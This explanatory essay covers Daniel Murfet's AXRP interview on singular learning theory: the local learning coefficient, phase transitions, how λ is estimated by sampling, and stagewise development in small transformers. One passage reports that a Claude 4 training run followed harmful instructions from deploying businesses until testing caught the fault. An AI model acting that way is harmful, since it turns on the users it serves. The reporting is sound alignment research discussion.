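# Daniel Murfet's AXRP interview: singular learning theory and how a mathematician chooses alignment problems

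## The interview and the mathematics it rests on

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory with his students and collaborators since about 2000, using algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that equations define. For most of that time, few people outside his circle worked on it. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has tried to apply it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, made the case for this work in a long podcast interview.

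Daniel Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* is episode 31 of AXRP, a podcast about research on catastrophic risk from AI, and was released on 7 May 2024. Filan, the host, works in that field and had attended a week of lectures on singular learning theory the previous summer. Murfet was then at the University of Melbourne and now works at Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Over two and a half hours, they discuss what the theory is, whether learning proceeds in jumps, how to measure the theory's central quantity, and what the theory implies for generalization, meaning performance on new data. They then discuss how the theory came into alignment research, what it might contribute, whether it could also speed up dangerous AI, and which problems remain open. Murfet credits nearly all the theory he explains to Watanabe and distinguishes it from his own group's later work.

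### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights. Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different distributions and that every infinitesimal change of the parameters changes the distribution. The second assumption means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to each small change, has no direction of zero response. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular otherwise.

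Much of the standard theory depends on regularity. In a regular model, for example, the Bayesian posterior (the probability given to each parameter setting after seeing the data) settles into an ever narrower bell curve around the best parameter as data accumulate. The theorem behind this does not apply to neural networks, because different parameter settings can give the same function. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the function the network computes.

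Murfet regards symmetries like this one as boring. They are present more or less everywhere, and one could imagine factoring them out. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) counted the parameters that matter in a small network with squared activations. A neuron with d incoming and p outgoing weights has d + p parameters, but at a typical solution the rescaling symmetry reduces the number that matter to d + p − 1.

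The theory becomes interesting because solutions also differ in their degeneracy, Murfet's word for any freedom to change a model's parameters without changing its behaviour. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which Murfet co-wrote, gives a good example. It studies a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the six from them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows form a regular polygon. The hexagon represents all six inputs, but the pentagon represents only five, so the sixth arrow and its bias can vary within limits without making the reconstruction worse. Both polygons can also be rotated without affecting the reconstruction, but the pentagon has three extra free parameters because it ignores an input.

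Filan points out early in the interview that freedoms to change parameters can also exclude one another. In the two-parameter model y = abx, if the right answer is always zero, the model is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0. Where both are zero, one can change either a or b and keep a perfect solution, but not both at once. The perfect solutions therefore form a cross instead of a smooth curve, and geometers call the centre of the cross a singularity.

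### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures degeneracy near a given solution. Murfet introduces it through the population loss, which is the loss averaged over all the data one could draw. Suppose that near some minimum this loss is a sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀², in ten parameters. No direction is free there, and λ is half the number of squares, so λ = 5. Suppose another minimum, at a somewhat higher loss, uses only eight squares. Two directions are now free, so the minimum is a flat two-dimensional sheet and λ = 4. The polygons follow the same rule. The network has 18 parameters, and rotation frees one, so the hexagon has λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, so its λ is 14/2 = 7. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution and, in the theory's sense, a simpler one.

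λ depends on the number of free directions and also on how the loss rises in the others. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives a formula in which a direction where the loss rises as x² contributes 1/2 to λ and one where it rises as x⁴ contributes 1/4. Adding x₉⁴ to the eight squares makes λ 4.25, between the 4 of a perfectly flat ninth direction and the 4.5 of one where the loss rises as x₉².

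When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions to λ add up. When it is a product of such terms, only the smallest contribution counts. These rules fit Murfet's description, near the end of the interview, of a loss as a set of constraints on the parameters. Requiring one constraint *and* another corresponds roughly to adding terms, and requiring one *or* the other corresponds to multiplying them. Each further "and" therefore raises λ, while an "or" adds only the smaller of its two constraints' contributions. This is why he thinks of λ as reflecting how much structure from the data a solution has captured.

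The actual definition is about volume. Fix a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. With a loss of x² those settings form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), and with x⁴ an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), which is much longer when ε is small. In general, as ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that usually equals 1. (At the centre of the cross above, m = 2.) With λ = 5, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2⁵ = 32; with λ = 4, by 16. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, another paper with Murfet among its authors, accordingly describe λ as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an already small error. They also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged.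 Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore does not affect it, whereas the same rescaling defeats older measures of flatness based on the curvature of the loss.

The volume law rests on a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which shows that a change of coordinates can turn even a complicated singularity into a simple product of powers, whose exponents determine λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) credits Watanabe with first applying the theorem to learning. Finding such coordinates for a particular network is hard. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) lists exact values for linear networks and some special three-layer ones, but proves only upper bounds for a wider class of three-layer networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

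In this theory, λ is the measure of a solution's simplicity. It reflects how tightly a particular model's parameters must be set to implement the solution, which need not match how simple the solution looks to a person. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table so that the identity has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is the simpler of the two. The researchers acknowledge that the example is contrived and suspect that λ matches intuitive simplicity better in real networks, but they call this a direction for future work.

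### Free energy and phase transitions

λ matters because it helps decide where the posterior puts its weight. Take a region of parameter space around one solution and let n be the number of data samples. The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight, up to a constant that all regions share, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe's central result, in the local form that Murfet uses, is

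F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the solution and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. The second follows from the volume law. Only parameters within about 1/n of the minimum loss keep much weight, their volume shrinks like n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

The formula omits two smaller terms. One is −(m − 1) log log n, which is zero when m = 1. The other stays roughly constant as n grows and includes the prior, the region's probability before any data.

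For example, solution A might have a loss of 0.50 and λ = 2, while solution B has a slightly lower loss of 0.49 but is more complex, with λ = 5. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 3 log n, which happens near n = 2,325.

| Samples (n) | F of A | F of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 524.5 | about 45,000 to 1 for A |
| 2,000 | 1,015.2 | 1,018.0 | about 16 to 1 for A |
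| 2,325 | 1,178.0 | 1,178.0 | even |
| 3,000 | 1,516.0 | 1,510.0 | about 400 to 1 for B |

Because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, the posterior jumps from A to B rather than drifting gradually. SLT calls this a phase transition. The jump is typically from a simpler, cruder solution to a more complex, more accurate one, as in the example, because the accuracy term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n. If the two losses were equal, there would be no jump, and the odds in favor of A would keep growing as n³.

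The formula is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate as n grows without limit, so theory alone cannot settle whether it is any good at 600 samples. Murfet told Filan that the poorly understood smaller terms had made it reasonable to doubt whether such transitions occur even in toy systems. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on the polygons. They put in the losses of the pentagon and hexagon (0.06874 and 0.04819), their λ values and an estimate of the constant terms, and it gave a switch at n = 601. They then drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each value of n, and found the switch between 600 and 700. The agreement is impressive, but it depends on the constant terms, without which the formula gives roughly 445.

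The theorem behind the formula also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The toy model's loss fails this condition at its four-sided solutions. A second, more technical condition holds whenever some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether this second condition is reasonable for networks trained on real data.

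The n in these formulas counts samples, not training steps. A training run takes many steps over a dataset whose size may never change, and the theorem doesn't describe what happens from one step to the next. To see the posterior shift from A to B, one would compute it for 1,000 samples, then again for 2,000 and 3,000. The two processes can differ even in the toy model, where Chen and colleagues never saw ordinary training make the posterior's jump from pentagon to hexagon. Any wider resemblance between the posterior and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", as Wang and Murfet write in *Patterning* (2026).

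### Generalization error

The other result Murfet draws on is that, in Bayesian learning, the expected error on new data exceeds the lowest error the model could reach by about λ/n. With λ = 5 and n = 1,000, the excess is 0.005, and doubling the data halves it. For a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so the result reduces to the classical rule that bigger models need more data. A singular model can have far more than 2λ parameters.

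The result follows from the free energy formula. Watanabe shows that the expected loss on the next sample equals the expected rise in free energy when the dataset grows from n to n + 1 samples. The nL term rises by L, and λ log n rises by about λ/n.

Here, "generalization error" means the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true distribution and the Bayesian prediction. That prediction is an average over every parameter setting, weighted by the posterior, and no one can compute it for a large network. Machine learning researchers usually use the term for the test error of the one network that training produced. Murfet mentions a related quantity, the Gibbs generalization error, which averages the errors of individual parameter settings and comes closer to test error. He acknowledges that nobody has systematically closed the remaining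 gap.

A larger share of the posterior also doesn't always mean better predictions. Applying the λ/n rule to solutions A and B as two separate models gives expected losses at 1,000 samples of 0.50 + 0.002 = 0.502 for A and 0.49 + 0.005 = 0.495 for B. B predicts better from about n = 300 onward, yet at 1,000 samples A still has 45,000 times as much posterior weight, and it keeps the larger share until n reaches 2,325. Watanabe notes more generally that the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalization loss.

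## Why Murfet chose this problem, and his case for theory

Murfet took up singular learning theory out of scientific curiosity, before he thought it was relevant to AI safety. He trained as an algebraic geometer and spent years on pure geometry and its links with string theory. He then worked on linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. Friends and colleagues at UCLA, where he was a postdoctoral researcher, drew his attention to deep learning as it took off between 2012 and 2014, but at first he only followed the field.

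Murfet told Filan that two results persuaded him there was deep science in it. One was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The other was a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, which found that neural networks' errors fall along a predictable curve as the training data grow. Murfet looked for a way in through the mathematics he already knew and opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. He could not believe that geometry was useful for statistics, so he put the book away and returned to it only later.

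Alignment came up when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped to build the research programme, emailed to ask whether the theory was relevant to it. Murfet missed the first email, and when he answered, he said no. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's, seemed far from statistical learning. It was also unknown whether Watanabe's Bayesian results applied much to ordinary training.

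Murfet had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the difficulty of controlling intelligent machines, and thought the problem serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. He later came to believe that AI would work. He changed his mind about the problem's urgency when conversations with his former student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, and Gietelink Oldenziel's persistence, made him notice that these two views conflicted. By mid-2023 he was proposing to study how structure forms in neural networks, roughly as developmental biologists study embryos, with SLT's phase transitions marking the stages. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students turned this into a programme called developmental interpretability.

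The nonprofit Timaeus grew out of this work. Its announcement in late 2023 named Murfet as research director and listed events in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford within six months. He left academia in early 2025 to direct its research, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had founded a new nonprofit, Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Murfet has since moved there as part of the founding team. Resolution later announced a grant of $160 million, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs.

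### If machines do the mathematics

Murfet changed fields partly because he thought the problem was serious and he had a skill that few people working on it shared. He also thought machines could take away his reason for doing mathematics. He told Filan that he did it to add his "little brick" to a collective human effort to understand the world, not to compete or solve tricky puzzles. Without him, someone else might have taken decades to find the same thing, and bringing a discovery forward by that much seemed worth a career. But his work would no longer save decades if machines would soon do it all "for $.05 of electricity and in 20 seconds". Whether this was ten or thirty years away made little difference to him, because mathematics is such long-term work.

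Something close to it arrived within two and a half years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

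In August, OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 for each of ten problems that had seen no progress in a decade, still up to 40,000 times Murfet's figure of five cents. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI did not say how often it had spent the same amount and failed. But $2,000 is little compared with the years of work mathematicians had already put into such problems. Murfet also largely foresaw the effect on people in the field. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

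In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) disputes that mathematics is less worth doing when machines can produce proofs easily. He argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. The October results give this some support, since Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Murfet also valued understanding, so the objection applies to him. But it would not restore the value of decades of his work, because people can start studying a machine's proof on the day it appears.

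Machines could presumably do SLT research as well, but its deadline sets it apart from pure geometry. If alignment requires a theorem before someone builds a dangerous system, proving it a year earlier could matter a great deal, whereas it matters little whether a theorem in pure geometry is proved in 2027 or 2030.

Murfet did not put the argument this way to Filan, but Resolution's plans fit it. Resolution's launch announcement treats AI's mathematical ability as a reason to do more theory, because researchers can automate much of the work and because proofs help them discard bad ideas. People would still decide which theorems to prove and which definitions to use. Resolution said in June 2026, before the autumn's proofs, that models did not yet have this kind of judgment to the same degree as the best human researchers. Even if a model had excellent judgment, a proof checker could confirm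 only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions describe a real network. Resolution expects its own proofs to cover only toy cases and plans to test them by experiment.

### Why not the neural tangent kernel?

Murfet had other theories of deep learning to choose from, and Filan asked him about the best known. In a very wide network with suitable initial weights w₀, training barely moves each weight, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

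f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀).

Learning then amounts to linear regression with the entries of ∇f(w₀) as fixed features. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features.

Murfet said the study of infinitely wide networks at initialization was probably the main success of deep learning theory, because practitioners use it to choose learning rates and other settings. He did not trust it to describe the rest of training. As he understood it, its claims about that period are hypotheses or depend on correction terms, and none are as rigorous as SLT's results about the posterior. He stressed that this was an outsider's impression and that the two theories would probably connect at some point.

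Filan then raised a difficulty for SLT. Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, behave like the tangent kernel when their initial weights are large, but jump from one solution to the next during training when those weights are very small. If the prior represents the initial weights, they affect only a term in the free energy formula that does not grow with the sample size n. Murfet had not thought about the question, but he guessed that this term could explain the difference at ordinary sample sizes, since the constant terms had mattered in the polygon experiments.

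### Theory for alignment, theory for capabilities

People who worry about catastrophic risk often compare how much a project helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Filan raised the concern with Murfet that a better theory of deep learning might be as useful for causing disaster as for preventing it.

Murfet answered that he had discussed this at length with colleagues and still had no systematic way to weigh it. Experiments tend to return about as much insight as one puts in, but a piece of theory can suddenly explain many experiments at once, so his judgment could look foolish within six months. He thought the answer depended on whether progress in capabilities would stall. If capabilities need no further deep insight, they will advance anyway and theory adds little danger. If progress does stall, a theory of how data shape a network's structure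 could help someone design a better architecture that gets past the obstacle.

He thought the first possibility was more likely. He said capabilities had so far needed "essentially no theory", and that deep learning had worked because it was, in some sense, easy. He respected the people who built it, but the advances he knew from mathematics and physics had taken far deeper theory. Alignment looked to him like a different kind of problem, partly because of Nate Soares's argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment does. He didn't think empirical work had helped alignment tremendously yet. He suspected that success with capabilities had led researchers to underestimate how hard alignment is.

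Filan drew out four cases, according to whether each field has a theoretical blocker, an obstacle that only theory can remove.

| | Capabilities blocked | Capabilities not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment blocked** | Compare how fast theory would move each | Do theory |
| **Alignment not blocked** | Avoid theory | Compare how fast theory would move each |

Murfet liked this way of putting it, and his argument puts the world in the top right of the table. He was right that capabilities would keep advancing, as the mathematics of 2026 shows. But the table can mislead, because theory can speed up a field that doesn't strictly need it. Murfet's own example of successful theory, the work on very wide networks, helps engineers train large models. SLT could become useful in the same way, even if there is no blocker for it to remove.

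He also had a reason to go ahead that does not depend on the table. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face doom and then learn that a fairly small number of people thinking hard for a few years could have averted it. He would therefore try unless there was a very strong argument that trying is dangerous. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. The safeguards have become a little more definite since 2024, when Murfet spoke of favouring directions with a good balance of benefit to risk. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, but only after a review for dual use, meaning use for harm as well as good.

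Murfet told Filan that he would consider theory less valuable if the big labs' empirical work made significant contributions to the core problems of alignment while capabilities seemed stuck. Capabilities have clearly not stalled, and people disagree about whether the empirical work has made such contributions.

### Could empirical work be enough?

Murfet's remark about overconfidence does not apply to every optimist. As Filan read them, researchers such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Matthew Barnett are optimistic because they think the key to alignment lies in the data and people need only find a way to tap into it, not because they trust anyone's cleverness. Murfet also thinks that data largely determine what a network learns. So their disagreement is the narrower one of whether people can choose the data well enough by trial and error or need a theory to predict which lessons will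 last.

Murfet's exchange with Chris Olah of Anthropic about sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, illustrates the difference. Murfet recounts it in *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He was enthusiastic about the tools but worried that no mathematics connects them to generalization. A researcher might map a model's features, train the model further and have no guarantee that the map still holds. Olah replied that further training probably reuses the existing features for new purposes, and Anthropic's comparisons of features before and after such training are consistent with this. Murfet granted that this kind of empirical answer is reasonable but doubted that it could lead to a high level of assurance.

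Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised a case that favours the laboratories. While training Claude 4, Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset that teaches the model how to respond to harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it, and the model followed such instructions. Anthropic found the fault by testing the model's behaviour and corrected it. This works for faults that testers can provoke, but Murfet is more concerned about those that appear only in situations nobody has been able to test.

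*London Alignment Workshop 2026* covers talks from a research meeting that make a broader case for the empirical side. Adam Gleave proposed that AI rely, as civil and nuclear engineering do, on modular design, experimentally confirmed rules of thumb, and thorough testing of whole systems. In his view, the field already has workable tools but largely fails to use them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who spoke about making theory more useful to empirical researchers, complained that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected.

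Resolution replies that the laboratories' methods work but give no principled insight into when they will fail, so they cannot provide confidence before someone trains a superintelligent system. This is a good argument for wanting a theory, but it doesn't show that one will arrive in time or that it will be SLT. Resolution acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail.

### A tool in search of a problem

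Murfet had SLT before he had a problem to apply it to, which is usually a bad sign, and he knew it. He told Filan that Watanabe's book seemed designed to "nerd-snipe" him, meaning to capture his attention whether or not it was useful. He also thought that people had been right, a year before the interview, to wonder whether SLT was that kind of distraction for alignment. In his favour, he first said that the theory was no use for alignment, and changed his mind only after reading more about the problem. He also made a claim in his proposed programme that experiments could refute, namely that networks develop in stages which SLT can detect.

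SLT does not yet fully fit the problem. It describes ideal Bayesian inference and still needs to be extended to SGD or some other procedure that a computer can run. Its free energy formula also applies to so many singular models that it cannot by itself explain why transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, learn so much better than the others. Murfet acknowledged that most of the theoretical work concerned models other than neural networks, such as matrix factorizations and probabilistic graphical models, and that deep nonlinear networks remained poorly understood.

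Someone who accepts the theory could also question Murfet's choice of phase transitions as the main focus. Anyone who trains a model to be safe would need to know how that training will generalize even if networks learned smoothly. A theory of generalization might therefore come first, with stages of learning as one topic within it.

The choice still looks sound for one mathematician. Very few geometers work on alignment, so an hour of Murfet's time probably adds more there than an hour of another machine learning researcher's would, and if the idea fails, the loss is mostly his own. A field deciding where to put $160 million has to compare SLT with everything else it could fund. Resolution plans to spread its effort over several kinds of theory and experiment. It suggests that SLT might provide ways to control training by showing when to intervene, but could not determine how to use them,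 because that depends on how people want the model to behave.

### Problems for newcomers

When Filan asked what others could work on, Murfet sorted his answers by background. For people who know statistics or machine learning, he suggested finding out why stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) works. SGLD adds noise to ordinary training steps to draw approximate samples from the posterior, and researchers use these samples to estimate λ. The paper that introduced SGLD has a kind of proof that it should sample well, but Murfet said that this does not prove what people informally mean by SGLD working. He found the accuracy of SGLD's λ estimates mysterious, even for deep linear networks. An explanation might show how to improve the method, on which nearly all the group's measurements depend.

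A more hands-on project was to look for stages of development in more kinds of network, and researchers have taken this one up the most. By the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview, Timaeus had gone from models with a few million parameters to models with seven billion.

People who know more mathematics could study the singular fluctuation, ν, which is the theory's other main quantity along with λ. When the parameters vary according to the posterior, the loss on each of the n samples in a dataset varies too. For large n, ν is the expected value of half the sum of these n losses' variances. On average, the loss of the Bayesian prediction is higher on new samples than on the training samples by about 2ν/n. In a regular model with ten parameters that can match the true distribution, ν and λ both equal 5, so the gap at 1,000 samples is about 0.01. In a singular model the two can differ,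 and mathematicians know much less about ν than about λ.

The same calculation yields covariances, which show whether the losses on two samples tend to rise and fall together. Murfet hoped they would reveal finer structure than λ, and later work has pursued this idea. On Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland described an SLT version of influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample affects a model's behaviour. Covariances are also the basis of susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data.

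The task for geometers was to find a more intuitive route to λ than Hironaka's theorem, using jet schemes. A jet is a short path through parameter space, written as a polynomial in a time variable t and cut off at some power. The jet scheme collects the paths along which the loss stays at zero up to that power. For example, if the loss is x² and the path is x = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³, then both a₀ and a₁ must be zero for x² to have no terms below t⁴. That is half of the four coefficients, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, only a₀ must be zero. That is a quarter of the coefficients, and λ is 1/4.

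Murfet hoped this approach would help show which structures in a network survive a change in the data. He worked on it with the geometer Simon Lehalleur and the doctoral student Zhongtian Chen, and thought they were a few months from having a good starting point for others. When Hoogland described Timaeus's plans in 2025, he talked about larger models, steering the learning process and tracing behaviour back to data. He did not mention jet schemes or the puzzle of why SGLD works.

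## Measuring how networks learn in stages

To find out whether a network learns in stages, researchers have to measure λ many times during one training run. Exact values are rarely available, so Murfet's group uses an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. It randomly perturbs a trained network and measures how much the loss rises. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate.

The procedure starts at the trained parameters w* and lets SGLD wander around them, with a pull back towards w* added to each of its noisy steps. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the remaining ones, subtracts the loss at w* and scales the result:

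estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of data samples and β, the inverse temperature, equals 1/log n. A β below 1 weakens the influence of the data, so the sampled weights spread more widely than they would under the ordinary posterior.

The scaling follows from the volume law. The volume of settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, and the sampler weights each setting by e^(−nβε). The average rise in loss is therefore λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. With 1,000 samples, nβ is about 145, so the average rise should be 0.0345 for a solution with λ = 5 and 0.0276 for one with λ = 4.

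Watanabe proved that the estimate is correct on average as n grows, provided the samples come from this distribution, which SGLD doesn't guarantee. Murfet told Filan he had been "extremely pessimistic" about ever estimating λ for a model with a hundred million parameters. Finding the exact value for a single model could occupy a doctoral student, and an estimate seemed to need accurate samples from the posterior of a large network, which he doubts anyone will ever have. His colleague Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau tried SGLD anyway. The results led him to think that λ might depend on a few robust features of the posterior that even crude sampling can detect.

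### The test on deep linear networks

Checking the estimator requires large models with a known λ. Deep linear networks became suitable once the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their λ. These networks compute only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so their parameters are highly degenerate.

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) generated such networks at random, with up to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values across several orders of magnitude. The estimates also matched when they first found a solution by SGD. On a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step.

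The test was slightly easier than it looks because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the perfect solutions, whereas Furman and Lau estimated λ at randomly chosen solutions, where it could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by building solutions whose λ they could calculate. They went up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions, but only to about 10,000 for more typical ones, because calculating λ for those quickly becomes infeasible.

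In this benchmark, a significant share of plain SGLD's runs broke down numerically at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly. It also had a practical advantage on a small language model, where it failed outright if the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

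Nobody has yet explained why any of these methods work. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled. A linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N, so even with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance.

Murfet said that linear networks are in some ways less degenerate than real ones, and that researchers had "basically no idea" whether estimates of λ were accurate for language models. He thought the absolute values for those models were most likely wrong, but trusted changes in them more. In linear networks that start from very small weights, the rank of the learned map (roughly, how many independent directions it uses) rises in steps during training, and the estimate of λ jumps at each step.

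This trust is reasonable if the estimator's error stays roughly constant, because a constant error wouldn't change the timing of a jump. But Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the error varies with degeneracy. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions and was accurate elsewhere, while the adaptive methods overestimated it at the less degenerate solutions. Such errors would tend to exaggerate a change in λ rather than reverse it.

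### Stages in a small transformer

The main evidence for stages comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in a machine learning journal in 2025). The researchers, including Murfet, trained a language model with about three million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model had two layers of attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it briefly went flat. They set these boundaries before looking for changes in the model that coincided with the stages.

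| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form, and λ fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
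| LM5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Researchers at Anthropic had documented these heads in 2022, so Murfet's group did not invent this milestone to fit its stage boundaries. The group still looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, so some matches could be due to chance, although training runs from other random starting points divided into similar stages.

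Filan pointed out that the stages are slightly visible in the loss curve. Murfet agreed, but said that without the other results, interpreting those small bumps would feel like reading tea leaves. A second model in the same study is a clearer example of what the loss curve can fail to show. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from unusually large ones. Over the same period, the estimate of λ dropped sharply and many weights in the model's normalization layers shrank to zero.

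The experiments showed that changes in degeneracy and in structure happen together. They did not show that one causes the other, as the word "drives" in the paper's title implies, and the researchers leave that to future work. The periods of falling λ are also a puzzle, because the theory's standard transition raises λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but nobody has fully explained these stages.

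### One part of the network at a time

Large language models mostly show no plateaus in their loss, and Filan asked whether the phase transitions were a curiosity of small models. Murfet said this was unknown, although preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, showed similar stages. He guessed that a large model learns too many things at once. While one part has paused before developing some new structure, another is memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. Only a change that affects nearly everything, such as starting to learn from context, would show up in the whole model.

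If he is right, researchers should look for transitions in particular sets of weights and kinds of data. This idea led to the weight-restricted LLC. To compute it, researchers freeze every weight outside a chosen component, such as an attention head, and estimate λ with only that component's weights as parameters.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applied this to each head of the same kind of two-layer transformer. The heads' curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the researchers' separate classification of the heads by function. The match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because one of the four functional types was a catch-all for heads that fitted none of the others.

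Changing the data as well provided a better test. Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same λ, but when Wang and colleagues measured it on computer code, one had a much higher value. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. The predictions most affected by disabling this head involved more punctuation and special characters. λ helped them find something they had not known to look for, although the model was very small.

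### Does training follow the posterior?

All these stages appeared in training by SGD, whereas SLT's theorems concern the posterior. The toy model with the polygons allowed an early comparison of the two. SGD, like the posterior, moved between solutions in sudden jumps, with the loss falling and λ rising in steps. Murfet told Filan that SGD there seemed to do what the posterior "wants to do", though he said it was very unclear whether this holds in general. Even for the toy model, this somewhat overstates the similarity, because SGD never made the posterior's jump from pentagon to hexagon.

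Murfet's other argument relies on deep linear networks. Many researchers explain SGD's inductive bias by pointing out that, when initialized with small weights, these networks learn simple low-rank solutions first and more complex ones only when necessary. Murfet said the posterior's transitions follow the same pattern, so anyone willing to extend the linear case to deep learning in general has already accepted much of SLT's account. This is a fair reply to those researchers, but it doesn't support the extension, which he acknowledged was a big leap.

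He also expected the question to matter less over time. The estimator measures how the loss responds when the weights move, which is informative however the network was trained. If λ keeps changing when independent tests detect new structure, people can use it to monitor a training run without a theorem linking SGD to the posterior. Predicting which solution a future run will find is harder, because a prediction derived from the posterior must also hold for SGD.

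### From parameters to functions

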